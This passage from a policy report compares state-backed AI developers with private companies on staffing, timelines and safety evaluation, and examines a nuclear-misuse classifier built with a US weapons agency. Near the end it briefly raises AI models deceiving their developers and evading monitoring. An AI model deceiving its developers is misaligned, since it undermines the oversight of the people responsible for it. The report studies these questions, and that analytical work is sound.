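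The Swiss team was also small. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists a core team of 17 and three leads, all from the federal universities in Lausanne and Zurich, besides many other contributors and advisers. The larger of the team's two models has 70 billion parameters, as many as a Llama model that Meta released in 2024. The team claimed results close to those of the best fully open models, a much easier standard to meet than frontier performance. Fully open models are those whose developers publish the training data and methods as well as the weights.

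Apertus's developers were unusually concerned with the law. Two of their advisers came from a law firm, and they left out material from websites whose owners had objected to AI training. They also changed the training method so that the models would memorise less text word for word, and tested the models on publicly available safety benchmarks. Some of these precautions reduce the data available for training, so part of the gap between Apertus and the best models may result from deliberate restraint.

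### The US national laboratories

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories employ thousands of scientists and own some of the world's fastest computers. Since November 2025 they have been at the centre of the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double American scientific productivity within a decade. DeepTech's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026) reports that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion by July 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the number of projects at 297 by October. The projects cover fields from nuclear energy to semiconductors, and most do not involve building a general AI model.

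The laboratories have trained models of their own. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, developed AuroraGPT with internal research funds. According to Thakur (2025), in *AuroraGPT*, Argonne's computing service offered scientists about 30 models by September 2025. They included several versions of AuroraGPT, one of which had seven billion parameters, and a Llama model with 405 billion. Argonne's *Evaluation and Safety* names 17 people on AuroraGPT's evaluation team, including outside researchers from Chicago, MIT and Pennsylvania. The team works on scientific benchmarks as well as safety.

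The department, however, turned to a start-up for its first Genesis model. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) announced a model of around a trillion parameters for release by the end of the year. Arcee secured the computing power and does the training, while government scientists choose the problems, provide data and judge whether the results are sound. The arrangement resembles a single-contractor programme but may not meet the strict definition, because Arcee is building on its own models and could presumably continue without the government.

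Other parts of Genesis also rely on companies. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes AI agents built on the best reasoning models from American industry, and Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that a second start-up would provide models to the laboratories. Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (2026) reported that in October companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion, nearly half the federal commitment. According to DeepTech, a White House report acknowledged that a few companies had most of the engineering skill needed to train frontier models.

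Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who had left a national laboratory for Microsoft, predicted much of this in *A critique of the call for public AI* in 2024. He argued that staff would be the biggest obstacle to government-built AI and that the state could not "invest" its way out of the problem. He thought it would keep losing experts until it offered competitive pay, a compelling mission and a workplace that supported its best people. Elsewhere, he advised the laboratories to plan for staff constantly leaving for industry. This may work for scientific computing, but it would harm alignment work, where experience of past failures is valuable. Lockwood was employed by a large AI company when he wrote, and he said he was not an AI expert.

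The early budget suggests that building models was a low priority. According to Lockwood, the department assigned $320 million to Genesis in December 2025, and less than a tenth of that, $30 million, went to a consortium for AI models.

The plans for Genesis-Science-1 include sensible precautions. People must approve decisions about safety, publication and the use of resources, and the model will run its tools in isolated environments without general access to the U.S. Department of Energy's systems. But the weights will be public, so users could remove these precautions. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* makes each institution that uses the model responsible for its own controls.

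The timetable was also tight. Applications to contribute tests and training environments closed on 25 August 2026, and successful applicants had to deliver by 14 September (U.S. Department of Energy (2026)). That left only twenty days to choose applicants and finish a good test of a new model, although the department planned further rounds every three months. The project shows that a government can hire a company to avoid the delays of building its own team and still leave little time for evaluation.

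### Comparison with private companies

Companies also differ widely in how they report safety work. Anthropic publishes long assessments with its models, though it did not submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published a short one about six weeks later. This table compares the four public developers with these two companies. The xAI entry is older than the others and may not reflect the company's current practice.

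| Developer | Staff or money | Model | Position | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 21 authors on its 2026 risk report | Intern-S1-Pro, February 2026 | Claims to be among the best open models | Its risk report covers 13 models by others |
| TII | $300 million pledged in 2024 | Falcon-H1R, January 2026 | Much smaller than frontier models | TII, using public prompts and Meta's software |
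| Apertus | Core team of 17, plus three leads | Apertus, September 2025 | Claims to be near the best fully open models | The developers, using public benchmarks |
| US national laboratories | Over $5 billion for Genesis, mostly for other work | Genesis-Science-1, due by the end of 2026 | Unclear before release | Government scientists are to judge its work |
| Anthropic | 5,300 employees; $1.7 billion in staff costs in one quarter | Mythos, 2026 | At the frontier | The company, with faults found by AISI |
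| xAI | $20 billion raised in January 2026 | Grok 4, July 2025 | Near the frontier when released | The company, weeks after release |

By late 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). xAI had already published a draft of its framework when it released Grok 4, but this did not ensure a timely report. The state-backed Shanghai laboratory later tested Grok 4, along with other models, more thoroughly than xAI had reported doing at release.

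Concordia's work also makes it hard to separate state expertise from private expertise. In November 2026 it published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Z.AI, a private Chinese developer. The paper lists five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.AI. The same small organisation has therefore helped write risk frameworks for a state-backed laboratory and a private one. A government short of specialists could get similar help, but there may not be enough such organisations to support many developers at once.

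### The nuclear agency's work with Anthropic

Governments also have expertise that the labs lack. Much of what they know about nuclear weapons is secret, so a company cannot easily tell whether its model reveals dangerous information. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US nuclear weapons agency, began testing Anthropic's Claude models for this problem. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

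After a year of tests, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's staff to see it, and they used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups. Anthropic could not show the agency its users' conversations, so it wrote artificial ones to test the classifier, and the agency checked whether they were labelled correctly.

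Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed dangerous prompt, these figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were dangerous. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* says the test used more than 300 prompts, so probably only about 80 were harmless. With a sample that small, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be as high as 4%.

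Even a low false-alarm rate matters in ordinary use because dangerous conversations are very rare. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise more than ten false alarms for each real case it caught. The classifier did wrongly flag some conversations when Anthropic began using it, including ones about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

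Neither side could have done this alone. Because they worked together, the agency did not need to know how to train a language model, and Anthropic did not need to see the underlying secrets. National laboratory scientists have also helped companies less secretly. In February 2025, about 1,500 of them at nine laboratories tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on more than 2,800 scientific problems, partly to help the companies improve the models. Anthropic says it has since provided Claude to 10,000 scientists at Lawrence Livermore, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories.

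The nuclear work is a good template for preventing misuse in fields where the government has decades of experience, such as biological weapons. It is less useful for alignment, because no agency has a secret list of signs that a model is deceiving its developers, and the people best able to write one mostly work at the labs. A state programme would therefore start out knowing more about what a malicious user might want than about what its own model might do.

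### Speed and care

Not all four public developers are slow. TII and the Swiss team released models well short of the frontier, but they had chosen to build small or legally cautious ones. The Shanghai laboratory seems much closer to the frontier, and the Genesis Mission gave its contractor less than six months from announcement to release. A lack of talent may explain some of the remaining gap, but smaller budgets, less computing power and different goals may also explain it.

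It would also be unfair to call the two developers careless. A developer with a weak model has less reason to spend months testing it for sabotage. The Shanghai laboratory's research on deception is much more ambitious than its own models' abilities seem to require. The strongest criticisms are that the laboratory's risk report left out its own models and that the department allowed so little time for the first round of tests on Genesis-Science-1. Both developers release their weights openly, so they cannot withdraw a model if they find a serious fault later.

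None of these models is a good test of *f*, the chance that a dangerous system fails badly, because a model that cannot cause a catastrophe will not cause one however badly its developers manage it. The developers' record so far gives some information about *r*, since most public developers have not come close to building a dangerous system, but almost none about how they would handle one. These developers also differ from the kind of programme that worries people most, a secret military project, because they publish papers and invite outsiders to use their models.

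A fairer test would compare public and private developers whose models are about equally capable. Liu and colleagues have already tested seven open models from companies for deception and other risks. An outside team could run the same tests on Intern-S1-Pro, Apertus and Falcon to see whether the public developers' models behave worse than company models of similar ability.
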